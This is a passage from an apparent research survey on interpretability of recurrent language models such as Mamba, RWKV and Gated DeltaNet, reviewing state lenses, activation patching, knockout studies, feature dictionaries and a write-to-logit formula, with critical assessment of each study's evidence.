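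They tested whether the lenses could find a concept that the model needs but the prompt doesn't name. One prompt asks what lies north of the US state that contains the Space Needle, so the model has to identify the state before it can answer "Canada". Scores run from 0 to 1 and depend on how highly the lens ranks the hidden concept among all possible tokens.

In Mamba-2, the state lens outperformed the residual-stream version, the logit lens and the tuned lens on all six groups of tasks. It scored 0.80 on order of operations in arithmetic, against 0.46 for the residual-stream version, and 0.71 against 0.30 on correcting typing errors, but only 0.10 on poetry. In the other models, the better of two state lenses won on four or five groups, though choosing the better one for each group favours the state. Adding the state reading to the residual reading helped on at least five groups in every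 Mamba model.

This is good evidence that tools limited to the residual stream miss information in the state. It also weakens the objection, because a lens is evidently not restricted to depth. Wang and Reid also found that, in some but not all cases, words from earlier in a list remained readable in the state while their visibility in the residual stream changed.

The state lens accounts for time through its derivatives, because a change to a state entry affects the current output and, after each further round of decay, later ones. If every token reads the entry equally, the total effect over 100 tokens is proportional to 1 + a + a² + … + a⁹⁹, where a is the decay factor. The sum is about 10 for a factor of 0.9, 63 for 0.99 and 95 for 0.999. The lens therefore gives more weight to entries that decay slowly, so its weights roughly reflect timescale. Wang and Reid fitted it on texts of at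 most 128 tokens, which are too short to distinguish an entry that lasts hundreds of tokens from one that lasts thousands. They also built a second lens that omits the paths through later states, and comparing the two shows whether those paths improve the reading.

Wang and Reid's steering experiments show a gap between the concepts that can be read from a model and those it uses. They swapped one concept for another in the state, such as Brazil for Mexico, and state edits alone could make the model name the new concept. But when the task was to name the language spoken there, edited models often answered with the country instead of "Spanish". In Mamba-3, adding edits to the residual stream could also undo a success that state edits had achieved alone, so the two kinds of edit can interfere as well as overlap. They edited the state at every token of the prompt, so these experiments also don't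 test how long a single change lasts.

### How little is known about RWKV

Neither Wang and Reid nor Jiang studied RWKV. Paulo and colleagues used RWKV-4 for the lens and RWKV-5 for steering, so no version of RWKV had both tests. Both versions also lack the delta rule of RWKV-7, so results about their states may not apply to the current architecture.

In *DREAMSTATE*, Xiao (2026) examined the state of an RWKV-7 model with 0.1 billion parameters and noted that little research treats the state as something one can edit. Xiao ran the model on prompts that assign it a role, such as Linux terminal, nutritionist or poet, and plotted the final states in two dimensions. Technical roles formed one cluster and creative roles another. The state therefore differs between kinds of prompt. But the prompts within a group also share vocabulary, and several technical ones contain nearly the same instructions,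 so the clusters could reflect the wording as easily as a stored role.

Xiao then trained a second network to generate states from a text description and started RWKV-7 from them. In a few sample stories about perseverance, Xiao judged that blending two generated states made the writing more creative and coherent. There were no scores or repeated trials. The method generates a layer's state as a whole, so it can't identify which part carries the theme.

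Other work on RWKV-7's state has different aims. *State Tuning* (2025) adapts the model through its state to improve performance, and Young included RWKV-7 in the work on dictionaries for state writes. For RWKV, the lens and steering results support transfer through depth, and state steering shows that the state can influence what the model writes. Neither Paulo and colleagues nor Xiao measured how long a particular piece of information lasts in the state or changed the decay factors to test this.

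## Patching and circuit studies of Mamba

Activation patching can test whether Mamba has parts with separable jobs more directly than a lens or a probe can. It also shows at which token the model holds the information, as well as at which layer. The studies below cover Mamba and its close relatives, but not RWKV.

### Factual recall in Mamba-2.8b

Sharma and colleagues looked for the places where Mamba-2.8b recalls facts it learned in training, and ran the same tests on Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of similar size. One of their prompts is "Michael Jordan professionally played", which the model should complete with "basketball". They first ran this prompt and stored the activations. They then replaced Michael Jordan with Pelé, so that the answer became "soccer". Finally, they ran the Pelé prompt again with one stored value from the first run put back in its place. The indirect effect of that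 value is

IE = (p_patched − p_corrupted) / (p_clean − p_corrupted),

where each p is the probability of "basketball" in one of the three runs. An effect of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and an effect of 1 means that it fully restored the answer. For example, if the probability is 0.60 in the clean run, 0.05 in the corrupted run and 0.38 in the patched run, the effect is 0.33/0.55, or 0.6.

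Averaged over 400 facts, patches to the residual stream had large effects at two sites. One was the last token of the prompt in the later layers, where a patch restores most of the computation anyway. The other was the last token of the subject ("Jordan") in the early and middle layers. This second site is more informative, and it matches what other researchers had found in GPT models. Up to layer 46 the residual stream mattered almost only at the subject, and after layer 46 it mattered at the end of the prompt, a more abrupt shift than in Pythia.

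The division of work within a layer was less clear. In transformers, feed-forward outputs matter at the early site and attention outputs at the late site. Mamba's recurrence behaved like attention, since patching its output had a large effect only at the late site. But no part of Mamba behaved like the feed-forward layers. The output gate had a somewhat larger effect at the early site, though its effects were weak everywhere. These results therefore support the premise about separable jobs better for groups of layers than for parts within a layer.

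Sharma and colleagues also edited facts with ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). ROME treats a weight matrix as a lookup table and adds the product of one column and one row to it, so that a chosen input gives a new output. An edit might make the model complete "Emmanuel Macron is the President of" with "England". A good edit also works when the prompt is reworded, and it leaves facts about similar subjects unchanged.

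They tried 2,000 such edits on each of three matrices: the one that feeds the convolution and recurrence, the one that feeds the output gate, and the final projection back to the residual stream. Edits to all three worked in a range of early and middle layers, and edits to the final projection worked best. Edits to the gate's matrix failed suddenly at some middle layers. Edits to the gate's matrix and the final projection became less effective after about layer 43, which fits the change near layer 46. But earlier work on transformers found that the places where patching has the most effect aren't always the best places to edit, so a successful edit is weak evidence about where a model stores a fact.

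Another test replaced the model's computation from subject to answer with a linear approximation, built from derivatives averaged over five examples of a relation. Of 26 relations, the approximation gave the right answer for more than half of the facts in 10 for Mamba and 11 for Pythia. It did poorly in both models when a relation had many possible answers.

Sharma and colleagues speculate that the similarity comes from the task of predicting text from left to right. A model of any architecture can't recognise a whole name until the name ends. If they are right, the early site reflects the order of the text and should also appear in models with very different kinds of memory. The prompts also require little of the recurrent state, because the fact is in the weights and the state only has to carry the result from "Jordan" to the end of the prompt, two words later.

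### Why one connection is hard to cut

In a transformer, a researcher can stop token q from receiving anything from token k in a given attention head by setting one attention weight to zero. Sharma and colleagues found that setting Mamba's analogous hidden attention weight, α(q, k), to zero doesn't fully cut the connection.

1. The recurrence is linear, so token k's direct contribution to the output at token q is α(q, k) times the convolved input at token k. This is easy to subtract.

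2. The convolution spans four tokens, so the convolved inputs at tokens k+1, k+2 and k+3 also contain some of token k. Each of them has its own path to token q.

3. Between the convolution and the recurrence, Mamba applies the nonlinear function SiLU(x) = x/(1 + e^(−x)), so the later inputs don't divide neatly into a share from token k and a share from the others. Suppose that token k adds 1 to the convolution's sum at token k+1 and the other tokens add 1 between them. The result is SiLU(2), or 1.76. Without token k it would be SiLU(1), or 0.73, so token k seems to contribute 1.03. But token k alone would also give 0.73.

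When the researchers subtracted only token k's direct contribution, Mamba could often still use information from token k in copying and factual recall. So they blocked all information passing from a token to later ones within a layer, by replacing the token's input to the convolution with an average over 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. They did this in ten neighbouring layers at a time, for 700 facts.

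Blocking the subject did the most damage in the first layers, where the model has to combine the tokens of a name, and in layers 43 to 48, where information about the subject apparently moves to later tokens. Blocking the other words, which specify the relation, lowered the probability of the right answer by up to half in the early-middle layers. Because the block also affects every token between the subject and the end, Sharma and colleagues could not isolate what the last token receives directly.

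The nonlinearity rules out a simple subtraction, but the Mamba equations allow a researcher to compute the layer a second time with token k's input replaced, and take only the output at token q from this second computation. Token q would then receive nothing from token k within that layer, through either the convolution or the state, and the outputs at all other tokens would stay the same. This would also remove token k's effect on the selection gates of the next three tokens, so it would measure token k's whole influence on q, including its effect on how long other information lasts.

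### Cutting connections through the state

In *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) set the hidden attention weight to zero and accept the leak through the convolution. Sharma and colleagues had found much the same cut incomplete, but Endy and colleagues apply it to every token of the subject and in nine consecutive layers at once. They used 672 factual prompts that all their main models completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by". The models included Mamba and Mamba-2 with 130 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the 7-billion-parameter Falcon-Mamba, and several transformers.

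Cutting the connections from the subject to the last token lowered the probability of the right answer in every model, especially in the layers around 70% of the way up. GPT-2 depended on the relation words in its early layers, while the Mamba models depended on them in later ones. Nearly all the transformers relied heavily on the first token of the text, but the Mamba models did not.

The cut leaves the convolution intact, so the fall in probability is evidence that information about the subject reaches the last token through the recurrent state. The block in the 2024 study could not show this because it stops both routes, the convolution and the state. The state's role may be even larger than this fall suggests, because information that the convolution has copied into the tokens after the subject can still enter the state from there.

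In Mamba and Falcon-Mamba, cutting the last token's connection to itself in the final nine layers raised the probability of the right answer to nearly 1, whatever it had been before. In the 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba, cutting it in the last layer alone was enough to cause this rise. Endy and colleagues have no explanation for it. These numbers are therefore harder to interpret, because a cut can evidently change the output by disturbing the computation in ways that have little to do with missing information.

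They then sorted the channels of each layer by the learned constant A, which helps set how fast a channel's state decays. Cutting the subject's connections in the slowest third had nearly the same effect as cutting them in all channels, while cutting them in the fastest third had little or no effect. In this experiment, a dynamical quantity identifies which channels matter, as one would expect if componential and dynamical explanations fit together.

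Endy and colleagues call their analysis correlational. The cut shows that the slow channels matter for recall, but not that they matter because they are slow. Sorting by A alone ignores the gates, and a channel in the slowest third can still forget quickly if its gates are large. The distance is also very short in prompts like the one about Beats Music, where only three words follow the subject. If slow decay is the reason, fewer channels should matter as more text is inserted after the subject, and the slowest should be the last to remain.

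### A circuit for finding the missing name

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso studied a task whose answers depend on the prompt rather than on stored facts. For example, the prompt "Then, Sally, Martha and Edwin went to the restaurant. Edwin and Sally gave a drink to" should be completed with "Martha", the only name that appears once. They used mamba-370m, which has 48 layers, numbered from 0, and completes about 96% of such sentences correctly.

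If the marker that starts the text is token 0, "Martha" is token 5 and the final "to" is token 19. The circuit they propose works as follows:

1. Layers before layer 39 process the names, mostly in place, and pass on some information between tokens.
2. The convolution in layer 39 moves "Martha" one position forward, from token 5 to token 6 ("and").
3. At token 6, layer 39 writes the name into its recurrent state.
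4. The state carries the name through 13 more updates, to token 19.
5. At token 19, layer 39 reads the name out and adds it to the residual stream, and later layers turn it into the prediction.

Several experiments provide evidence that layer 39 is a bottleneck. Replacing a layer's input with its value from a corrupted sentence changed the answer most at layers 0 and 39. Setting the output of either layer to zero also greatly reduced accuracy, although about half of all the layers could be removed with little loss.

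In another experiment, the researchers corrupted the input to every layer's convolution, so that no layer could move information specific to the sentence between tokens. They then restored the layers one at a time, always choosing the one that helped most, until accuracy reached about 90%. Every resulting minimal set included layers 39 and 15, and layer 39 was always restored first. Only 18% of the sets included layer 0, so it usually works on each token separately. This search may miss other sets that would do as well. Nobody yet knows what layer 15 does.

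Maps of the recurrent state gave the first sign of the shift by one position. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso made them by measuring the cosine similarity (how closely two vectors point in the same direction) between what each token writes and the states at other tokens. The maps had lines one token after each name. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso warn that this measurement is not causal, because a write can remain visible in the state even if nothing uses it. It also can't show whether an earlier layer had already moved the names.

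They settled that question with patching. The convolution's output is a sum of contributions from the current and earlier tokens, and they replaced these one at a time. The previous token's contribution was the one that mattered, at the position after the name, so layer 39's own convolution makes the shift. They don't know why it does so.

To overwrite a name, they averaged the inputs to layer 39's recurrence at the token after each name, over 50 to 100 sentences. They then subtracted the original name's average and added another name's. The model preferred the new name more than 95% of the time. Averages from the first three name positions were interchangeable, but much less so with averages from the fourth and fifth, where a name appears for the second time. Layer 39 therefore receives repeated names in a different form. Its convolution effectively reaches back only two tokens, too few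 to detect the repetition, so an earlier layer must have supplied that information. The model may use this difference to rule out Sally and Edwin, but the circuit does not show how.

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso also patched the recurrent state, replacing it after a single token with the state from a corrupted sentence. In layer 39, this changed the answer whichever token they chose, from the one after the altered name to the end of the prompt. Unlike the similarity maps, this is causal evidence that one layer's state holds the needed information throughout that span.

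The state patch alone doesn't show whether layer 39 keeps the name or later tokens keep rewriting it. The overwriting experiment helps, although the researchers did not design it for this. If later tokens rewrote "Martha" from a copy in another layer, changing a single write at token 6 should often fail, because the original name would come back. It rarely failed, which is fairly good evidence that the name persists from one write. The result reveals little about the decay factors, though, because the name only has to last for 13 updates.

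Automated circuit discovery gave similar results. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso used gradients to estimate the effect of each connection between layers, kept the smallest set that gave 85% accuracy, and then pruned it by testing connections directly. The final circuit was 88% accurate on new sentences and included the shift in layer 39. These tools rank connections but don't explain what the connections do, so the account above rests mainly on the manual experiments.

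### Associative recall and the short convolution

Layer 39 is one case where a convolution prepares information for the state. In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) found a similar division of work in small models they trained on associative recall. In this task, the model reads key-value pairs, such as "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1", then one of the keys, and must return its value. If the key is C, the answer is 3. Their main experiments used 32 pairs and a vocabulary of 8,192 items.

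Transformers usually solve this task by induction, in which one layer copies each key to the token that holds its value and a later layer uses the query to find the value with the matching key. To test for induction, Arora and colleagues corrupted the key in the prompt, then restored the original residual stream at a single token just before layer 1 (the second layer). The table gives the probability of the right answer, in percent, for the widest models. DeltaNet uses the delta rule, and Based alternates short convolutions with a simplified form of attention.

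| Model | Original prompt | Key corrupted | Restored at key | Restored at value | Restored at query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100.0 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 84.7 |

In the transformer and Based, the information is at the value token when layer 1 begins, as induction requires. In Mamba and DeltaNet, it is already at the query by then, so layer 0 does both steps alone. Models with fairly similar accuracy can therefore work quite differently.

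Arora and colleagues then changed the width of Mamba's convolution. The model learned the task with a width of 2 or more, but failed with a width of 1, which excludes the previous token, or with no convolution. Patching the convolution's output showed that the convolution moves information about the key to later tokens. They conclude that the convolution links key and value, and that the recurrence only retrieves the result.

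*On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* by Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026) describes a minimal circuit that would work this way. In the example above, the convolution at token "3" combines it with the previous token, C. The recurrence then stores the pair under C. Leaving out compression, the output for a query q is

y = Σ x_τ (x_(τ−1) · q),

where the sum runs over the tokens so far and x_τ is the vector for token τ. If different tokens have vectors at right angles, every term is zero except the one where the previous token matches the query, so the sum returns 3.

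Perfectly separate vectors would need as many dimensions as there are items in the vocabulary. Real models use fewer, so the vectors overlap a little and each stored pair adds some noise to the answer. Koren and colleagues prove that, for reliable recall, the product of state size and embedding size must grow in proportion to the number of pairs times the logarithm of the vocabulary size. Doubling the number of pairs therefore doubles the required product, while doubling the vocabulary from 1,024 to 2,048 raises it by only 10%. These predictions matched the accuracy of trained linear models and, after the researchers fitted a constant, that of full Mamba models. The researchers also projected a recurrent state back onto the vocabulary and recovered a recognisable table of keys and values.

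This is one of the better cases for the view that componential explanation is enough. The minimal model has no decay, since every step keeps all of the old state. Yet the account predicts how often recall succeeds using only the parts and their sizes. It may work because the task is short. With 16 pairs and one query, the text has only 33 tokens, and training can set the decay factors so close to 1 that little fades. Over 10,000 tokens, the account would need to include decay or show that the model can still avoid it.

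Koren and colleagues name a 2025 study by Bick and colleagues as the closest to their own. Bick and colleagues analyse how models retrieve information from the context through a mechanism called gather-and-aggregate, but they do not study associative recall or derive capacity limits.

*Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* offers weaker evidence about induction. It reports high cosine similarity between Mamba's recurrent states at matching positions in a repeated sequence. But matching positions follow the same recent tokens, which update the state in similar ways, so the states should be similar even if the model never uses them to copy anything. The patching results of Arora and colleagues don't have this problem.

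Arora and colleagues also tested a harder task in which a grammar generates the text, so keys and values need not be next to each other. Mamba used the same mechanism as before when it had its convolution. It could also learn the task without the convolution, by using two layers as a transformer does. The recurrence can therefore link keys to values itself, although the convolution does this in the standard model.

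### What the circuits show about memory

One could object that the convolution's role weakens these circuits as evidence about recurrent memory. A convolution that spans four tokens is a fixed, local operation that a transformer could also include. If much of the computation that patching locates happens there, the circuits may be easy to find because that part of the model is barely recurrent.

*Achilles' Heel of Mamba* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives this objection its best support. The researchers trained small models on sequences of eight numbers, in which two "anchor" numbers specify what to add to or subtract from the number before them. For example, anchor 4 means "subtract 8" and anchor 3 means "subtract 2", so 33 followed by 4 and 3 should give 23. When the researchers zeroed every connection that runs through the state from these three numbers to later tokens, the output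 hardly changed. They then replaced the convolution's outputs at the later tokens with those from a sequence with different anchors, and the model nearly always gave the answer for those anchors.

In this task, then, the information travels through the convolutions and the state does almost nothing. But the sequences are so short that this is very weak evidence that the state is unimportant in general. Each layer's convolution reaches three tokens back, so two layers reach six and three layers reach nine, which is more than a whole sequence.

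A second task separated the numbers by more than the convolutions could reach. The model received five different orderings of three numbers, then some filler, then one of the orderings reversed, and had to identify which ordering had been reversed. Mamba learned the training examples perfectly but did no better than chance on new ones. It succeeded when Chen and colleagues gave the recurrence direct access to the inputs, bypassing the convolution, and added information about position, so the state could evidently support the matching. The convolution caused the difficulty because it mixes neighbouring tokens in a way that depends on their order, so the recurrence receives quite different input when a sequence is reversed. Chen and colleagues caution that their models are small and their data artificial, and that larger models may behave differently.

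The objection is more serious for a deep model because the convolutions' reach adds up across layers. In mamba-370m they effectively reach back two tokens per layer, so 48 layers could in principle carry information across 96 tokens without using the recurrent state, and the name task needs at most 16. Finding that some layer moves a name to the end of such a prompt is therefore not evidence of recurrent memory unless the experiment separates the effect of the convolutions from that of the recurrent state.

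Three of the studies separate the state from the convolution, and they show that information travels between tokens through the state. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso changed the model's answer by replacing layer 39's state at tokens well after the name. Endy and colleagues lowered the probability of correct facts by cutting connections through the state while leaving the convolution alone. In the recall task of Arora and colleagues, Mamba's first layer alone brings the answer to the query. That layer's convolution reaches back only three tokens, and the first key is about 65 tokens from the query, so the state has to carry the information most of the way. Defenders of circuit methods can fairly claim that these methods have found real uses of recurrent memory.

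The objection still holds for long memory. The table compares the distances and shows where each study intervened.

| Study | Task | Distance from information to prediction | Model size | Patched the recurrent state? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | Factual recall | 2 words in the example | 2.8 billion parameters | No; residual stream and outputs of layer parts |
| Ensign and Garriga-Alonso | Finding the missing name | 12 to 16 tokens | 370 million parameters | Yes |
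| Endy and colleagues | Factual recall | 3 words in the example | 130 million to 7 billion parameters | No; cut connections through it |
| Arora and colleagues | Associative recall | About 3 to 65 tokens | Small, with vectors of 16 to 256 entries | No; layer inputs and convolution outputs |
| Chen and colleagues | Combining two operations | At most 7 tokens | Small, with vectors of 32 entries | No; cut connections through it and swapped convolution outputs |

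The only study here that patched the state used prompts of 20 tokens, and the longest distance in the table is about 65 tokens. Even that distance is too short to show whether the state would still hold the information after 2,000 tokens.

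## Feature dictionaries for activations and for state writes

Patching can show that a value matters without showing what it stands for. Sparse autoencoders are meant to help by supplying dictionary items, or features, that a person may be able to interpret. Two comparisons of Mamba with transformers use dictionaries for the residual stream, while Young's WriteSAE describes what tokens write into the recurrent state.

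### Features that Mamba shares with a transformer

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, compared Mamba-130M with Pythia-160M, a transformer with the same tokenizer and training data. They trained a separate SAE, with 24,576 features, on the residual stream after each layer of both models. They then ran the models on a million tokens of web text and, for each Pythia feature, found the Mamba feature whose activity had the highest Pearson correlation with it. A correlation of 1 means that two features rise and fall exactly together.

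The correlation between a Pythia feature and its best match in Mamba averaged 0.74. The average was 0.76 for matches in a second Pythia model trained from a different random seed, and 0.81 for matches in a second set of SAEs trained on the original Pythia. Changing the architecture therefore lowered the average only slightly more than changing the seed did. Individual neurons showed almost no similarity between Mamba and Pythia. Matching features tended to sit at the same relative depth, so a feature in layer 3 of Pythia's 12 layers usually had its match near layer 6 of Mamba's 24. A repeat with a small RWKV-4 model gave similar but slightly lower correlations.

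The comparison slightly favours Mamba, which has twice as many layers and so offers about 590,000 candidate features, against about 295,000 for the second Pythia. The closest matches are the least informative. More than 30% of Pythia's features had a match with a correlation above 0.95, but features that match this well usually respond to one particular token, and both models receive the tokens as input. Features with broader themes mostly had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, but the models still clearly share much more than single-token features. As with the tuned lens, though, a match with Pythia reveals little about how Mamba's state kept the information.

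In *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026) report even closer agreement, apart from a few features that Mamba seems to group in its own way. They compared the middle layers of Mamba-130m and Pythia-70m on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia, using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of tokens on which both features are active divided by the number on which at least one is. They count a Mamba feature as aligned if its best match in Pythia scores above 0.35, and 99.98% of Mamba's features meet that threshold.

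This is weaker evidence than it sounds. The highest score for any feature was 0.41, so even the best-matched pair disagreed on more than half of the tokens where either feature was active. Nagaraj and colleagues also chose the threshold after seeing the scores and had no baseline for chance agreement. Two unrelated features would score 0.35 if each were active on 52% of tokens, but only 0.005 if each were active on 1%. Nagaraj and colleagues suggest comparing random pairs in future work, which would show how much of the agreement is due to chance.

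Nagaraj and colleagues' evidence that Mamba and Pythia features group inputs differently comes mainly from one pair of features. The Mamba feature responds to times in tables, slashes in web addresses, the hyphen in "K-12" and capital letters in foreign words. Its closest counterpart in Pythia responds only to the line break after a time in a table. Nagaraj and colleagues suggest that Mamba has to combine unrelated things because its state has a fixed size. But their Mamba dictionary had 12,288 features and their Pythia dictionary had 32,768. A smaller dictionary tends to group more things together whatever the model, so the difference could come from dictionary size. They acknowledge this and call the result a hypothesis. The obvious check would be to use dictionaries of equal size, like those of Wang and colleagues.

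Nagaraj and colleagues also suggest that some Mamba features mark places where the state resets, such as the "External links" heading near the end of a Wikipedia article. A researcher can't test this with a dictionary for the residual stream, but could check whether the selection gates are large at that token.

### One write that lasts over a hundred tokens

Wang and colleagues then studied induction in the same Mamba model. If token B followed token A earlier in a text, the model tends to predict B when A appears again. They used path patching, which replaces a value but lets the change affect the output only along chosen connections. The table shows how far the logit of B fell when they replaced one layer's recurrent state just before the second A. Each row is an average over 128 random sequences.

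| Tokens between the two As | Layer 17 | Layer 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 9.65 | 2.02 |
| 16 | 8.09 | 1.81 |
| 32 | 8.73 | 1.48 |
| 64 | 10.16 | 0.99 |
| 128 | 8.44 | 0.66 |

Layer 17 is the main carrier at every distance. Wang and colleagues then replaced the input to layer 17's recurrence one token at a time. Only the replacement at the token after B mattered, and it lowered the logit by 9 to 17. The convolution had combined A and B at that token, so the state receives the pair one token later than it could. Wang and colleagues call this the off-by-one pattern and don't know why it occurs. They also saw it in the missing-name task, and it matches the shift that Ensign and Garriga-Alonso found in layer 39 of a larger Mamba.

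This experiment also helps show whether a layer keeps information or keeps rewriting it. At the longest distance, changing one write in layer 17 lowered the logit of B by about 9, although the change could act only through that layer's own state some 125 tokens later. The first write must therefore have survived that long, roughly ten times as long as the name had to last in Ensign and Garriga-Alonso's prompts.

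The values in the layer 20 column look like decay. If the effect fell exponentially from 2.02 to 0.66 over 120 tokens, its time constant would be about 107 tokens. But the fall is not exactly exponential, and a logit need not shrink in proportion to the state. Interference from the added random tokens could also weaken the effect. Knowing the decay factors of the two layers would help separate these explanations, and could help predict how far beyond 128 tokens layer 17 would still have an effect.

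### A dictionary of writes

In the Gated DeltaNet layers of Qwen3.5-0.8B, the state of one head is a 128 × 128 matrix, which has 16,384 entries. Young gives each dictionary item the same form as a write, vwᵀ, where v acts as the value and w as the key, so an item needs only 256 numbers and can replace a write.

WriteSAE learns its items from states, not from writes. It was trained on 5,000 web texts of 1,024 tokens each and could use at most 32 items to describe each state. In the main dictionary, only 316 of the 2,048 items were ever active on held-out text.

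The replacement test works as follows:

1. Pick a token at which the SAE uses at least one item, and take the item with the largest coefficient.
2. Remove the model's own write at that token and insert the item, multiplied by its coefficient.
3. Run the rest of the model and measure how far the next-token prediction has moved from the original. The measure is the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical.
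4. Repeat this with the write deleted and nothing in its place, and again with a random item at the same coefficient.

The learned item disturbed the prediction less than deletion did at 92.4% of 4,851 positions in Qwen3.5-0.8B, taken from one head in each of three layers, and at 88.1% of 2,500 positions in Mamba-2-370M. A random item of similar size generally did more damage than deletion, which shows that the direction of the learned item matters.

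Deletion is a fairly weak baseline, though. In layer 9 of Qwen, the median divergence was 0.40 when the learned item replaced the write and 1.09 when the write was deleted, but in layer 1 it was 2.07 and 2.82. In another analysis of layer 9, the model's top prediction still changed at about 40% of positions with the learned item, compared with 63% to 70% with deletion. The items therefore capture part of what a write does, but often not enough to keep the top prediction the same.

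Another of Young's results is hard to reconcile with these large effects. Deleting the writes wherever the larger of two classes of items was active raised the model's loss by only 0.005 bits per token. If deleting a single write changes the top prediction more than half of the time, deleting many should raise the loss by more than this.

The special shape of the items also helped in only one of two tests. Young trained an ordinary SAE on the same states and reduced each reconstructed state to its strongest value-key product. In layer 9 of Qwen, this did as well as WriteSAE (91.4% against 91.3%). In a smaller test on Mamba-2, WriteSAE did better (82.9% against 76.3%).

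### From a write to a logit

Young also derives a formula for the effect of a write on a later prediction. Suppose we add vwᵀ to one head's state at token s and compare the run with an unchanged one. The later writes in that layer are the same in both runs, so they cancel. The difference D between the two states then follows the gated delta rule without its write:

Dₜ = αₜ Dₜ₋₁ (I − βₜ kₜ kₜᵀ).

If w is at right angles to the later keys, the term with β has no effect, and each token only multiplies D by its forget gate α. When a query q reads the state at token t, the difference in the head's output is v, multiplied by w · q and by all the gates since the write. The last step compares v with u, the vector that the model's output matrix uses for the token in question:

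change in logit ≈ G × (w · q) × (v · u), where G = αₛ₊₁ αₛ₊₂ ⋯ αₜ.

The first factor, G, is the share of the write that survives. The second measures how well the write's key matches the query, and so whether the model reads the write at this point. The third measures how strongly the write's value favours a particular output token.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose every forget gate is 0.98, w · q is 0.5, and v · u is 3. After 20 tokens, G is 0.98²⁰, or 0.67, and the logit rises by 0.67 × 0.5 × 3, or about 1.0, which multiplies the token's odds by about 2.7. After 100 tokens, G is 0.13 and the rise is only 0.2. If one of the first 20 tokens has a gate of 0.1, the rise at token 20 is only 0.1. The formula would leave out erasure by the delta rule, which removes 80% of the write if a later token has the same key and β is 0.8, regardless of the forget gates.

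The formula combines componential and dynamical explanations in a single prediction. The second and third factors are componential, since they describe what a part contributes and which other part reads it. G is dynamical, the same product of decay factors that determines how long a write lasts in Mamba. Without G, the formula would give the same answer after 20 tokens as after 100.

The accuracy of the prediction is less clear. Young reports a median R² of 0.98 for Qwen3.5-0.8B, where R² is 1 for a perfect prediction, 0 for one that does no better than always guessing the average, and negative for one that does worse. Young states in the main text that the formula has no fitted parameters, but according to the appendix, G was fitted by least squares, with a separate value for each combination of prompt, item and output token. The fitted G also includes any effect of later layers on the write.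 Young says that the fitted values roughly follow the product of the gates, but the high R² does not test this, because it was calculated with the fitted values instead of the product.

Another experiment better measures the formula's accuracy. Young used the formula to choose writes that should raise a given token's logit, then made each write at a single position. The logit moved in the predicted direction in 84.6% of 2,000 trials, but the predicted sizes matched the actual changes poorly, with a correlation of 0.16 and an R² of −0.06. The formula therefore seems useful for choosing a direction, but there is little evidence that it can predict how much a write will change the logit.

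Larger edits had stronger effects. Young inserted the chosen write at three consecutive tokens, each time making it three times the size of the model's own write. When the model had initially ranked the target token between 100th and 1,000th, the share of continuations containing it rose from 33% to 100%. Targets from outside the context, most of which the model had initially ranked far lower, never appeared. Deleting a single item's contribution had a smaller effect, lowering the probability of the token that the item promotes by a median of 11%. The model ranked that token about 68,000th before the deletion.

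### Where replacement fails

The replacement test succeeded in two of the five models below. A result near 50% means substituting the learned item worked no better than deleting the write.

| Model | Item better than deletion | Positions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 92.4% | 4,851 |
| Mamba-2-370M | 88.1% | 2,500 |
| DeltaNet-1.3B, no forget gate | 48.3% | 395 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 48% | 600 |
| RWKV-7-1.5B | 45.3% | 6,591 |

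Each failure comes from one head in one layer, so other heads might do better. But the RWKV-7 result matters because it comes from the only causal test of a write dictionary in that family. Young concludes that learned items still beat deletion in RWKV-7, but this figure doesn't support that.

DeltaNet is the most instructive failure. Some dictionary items for DeltaNet pointed in almost the same direction as the model's writes (cosine similarity 0.997), but replacement still failed. Young attributes this to the model never fading its state, so that the state at any token mostly reflects accumulated history. A dictionary trained on such states learns the average of many writes, not the write at the current token. If this is right, a dynamical property of the model helps determine whether a componential tool works on it.

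Decay can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3.5-4B has forget gates and replacement failed there too. The SAE for the 4B model reconstructed states more accurately than the one for the 0.8B model. Young concludes that a dictionary can learn to describe the whole state well without learning to imitate single writes, and proposes training on the writes directly. Some steering worked in a different layer of the 4B model. Strengthening items active at sentence boundaries reduced line breaks from 16.8 to 11.2 per 400 tokens, while strengthening random items did not reduce them. Young chose the best of several strengths after seeing the results, but the effect survived a correction for this. A similar attempt with items for proper nouns had no effect.

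The logit formula failed in Mamba-2, with an R² of −0.07, and edits based on it did not make target tokens appear more often in 3,600 trials. The third factor is a more likely cause than G, because it assumes that later layers don't change the direction of the write's value before it reaches the output. Young suggests instead that models without the same gate need a different version of G. But Mamba-2 has one decay factor per head and no delta rule, so the product of decay factors gives the surviving share exactly within that layer. The formula also failed in Qwen3.5-4B, which has the same gate as the smaller Qwen.

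Finally, the individual items depend on the training run. When Young retrained the SAE from different random seeds, fewer than 1% of the items reappeared with a cosine similarity above 0.9, although the two broad classes stayed similar in size. This doesn't invalidate the replacement test, since more than one item can be a good stand-in for the same write. But it is a reason not to treat a given item as one of the model's natural parts. A circuit built from such items could look quite different after retraining the dictionary.

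### Storing a sequence by size

All these dictionaries assume that only the directions present in an activation matter. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, by Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), gives a counterexample. They trained GRUs to read up to nine random tokens from a set of 30 and repeat them in order. The smallest networks stored the order in the magnitude of each token's representation, which was largest for the first token and smaller for each later one.

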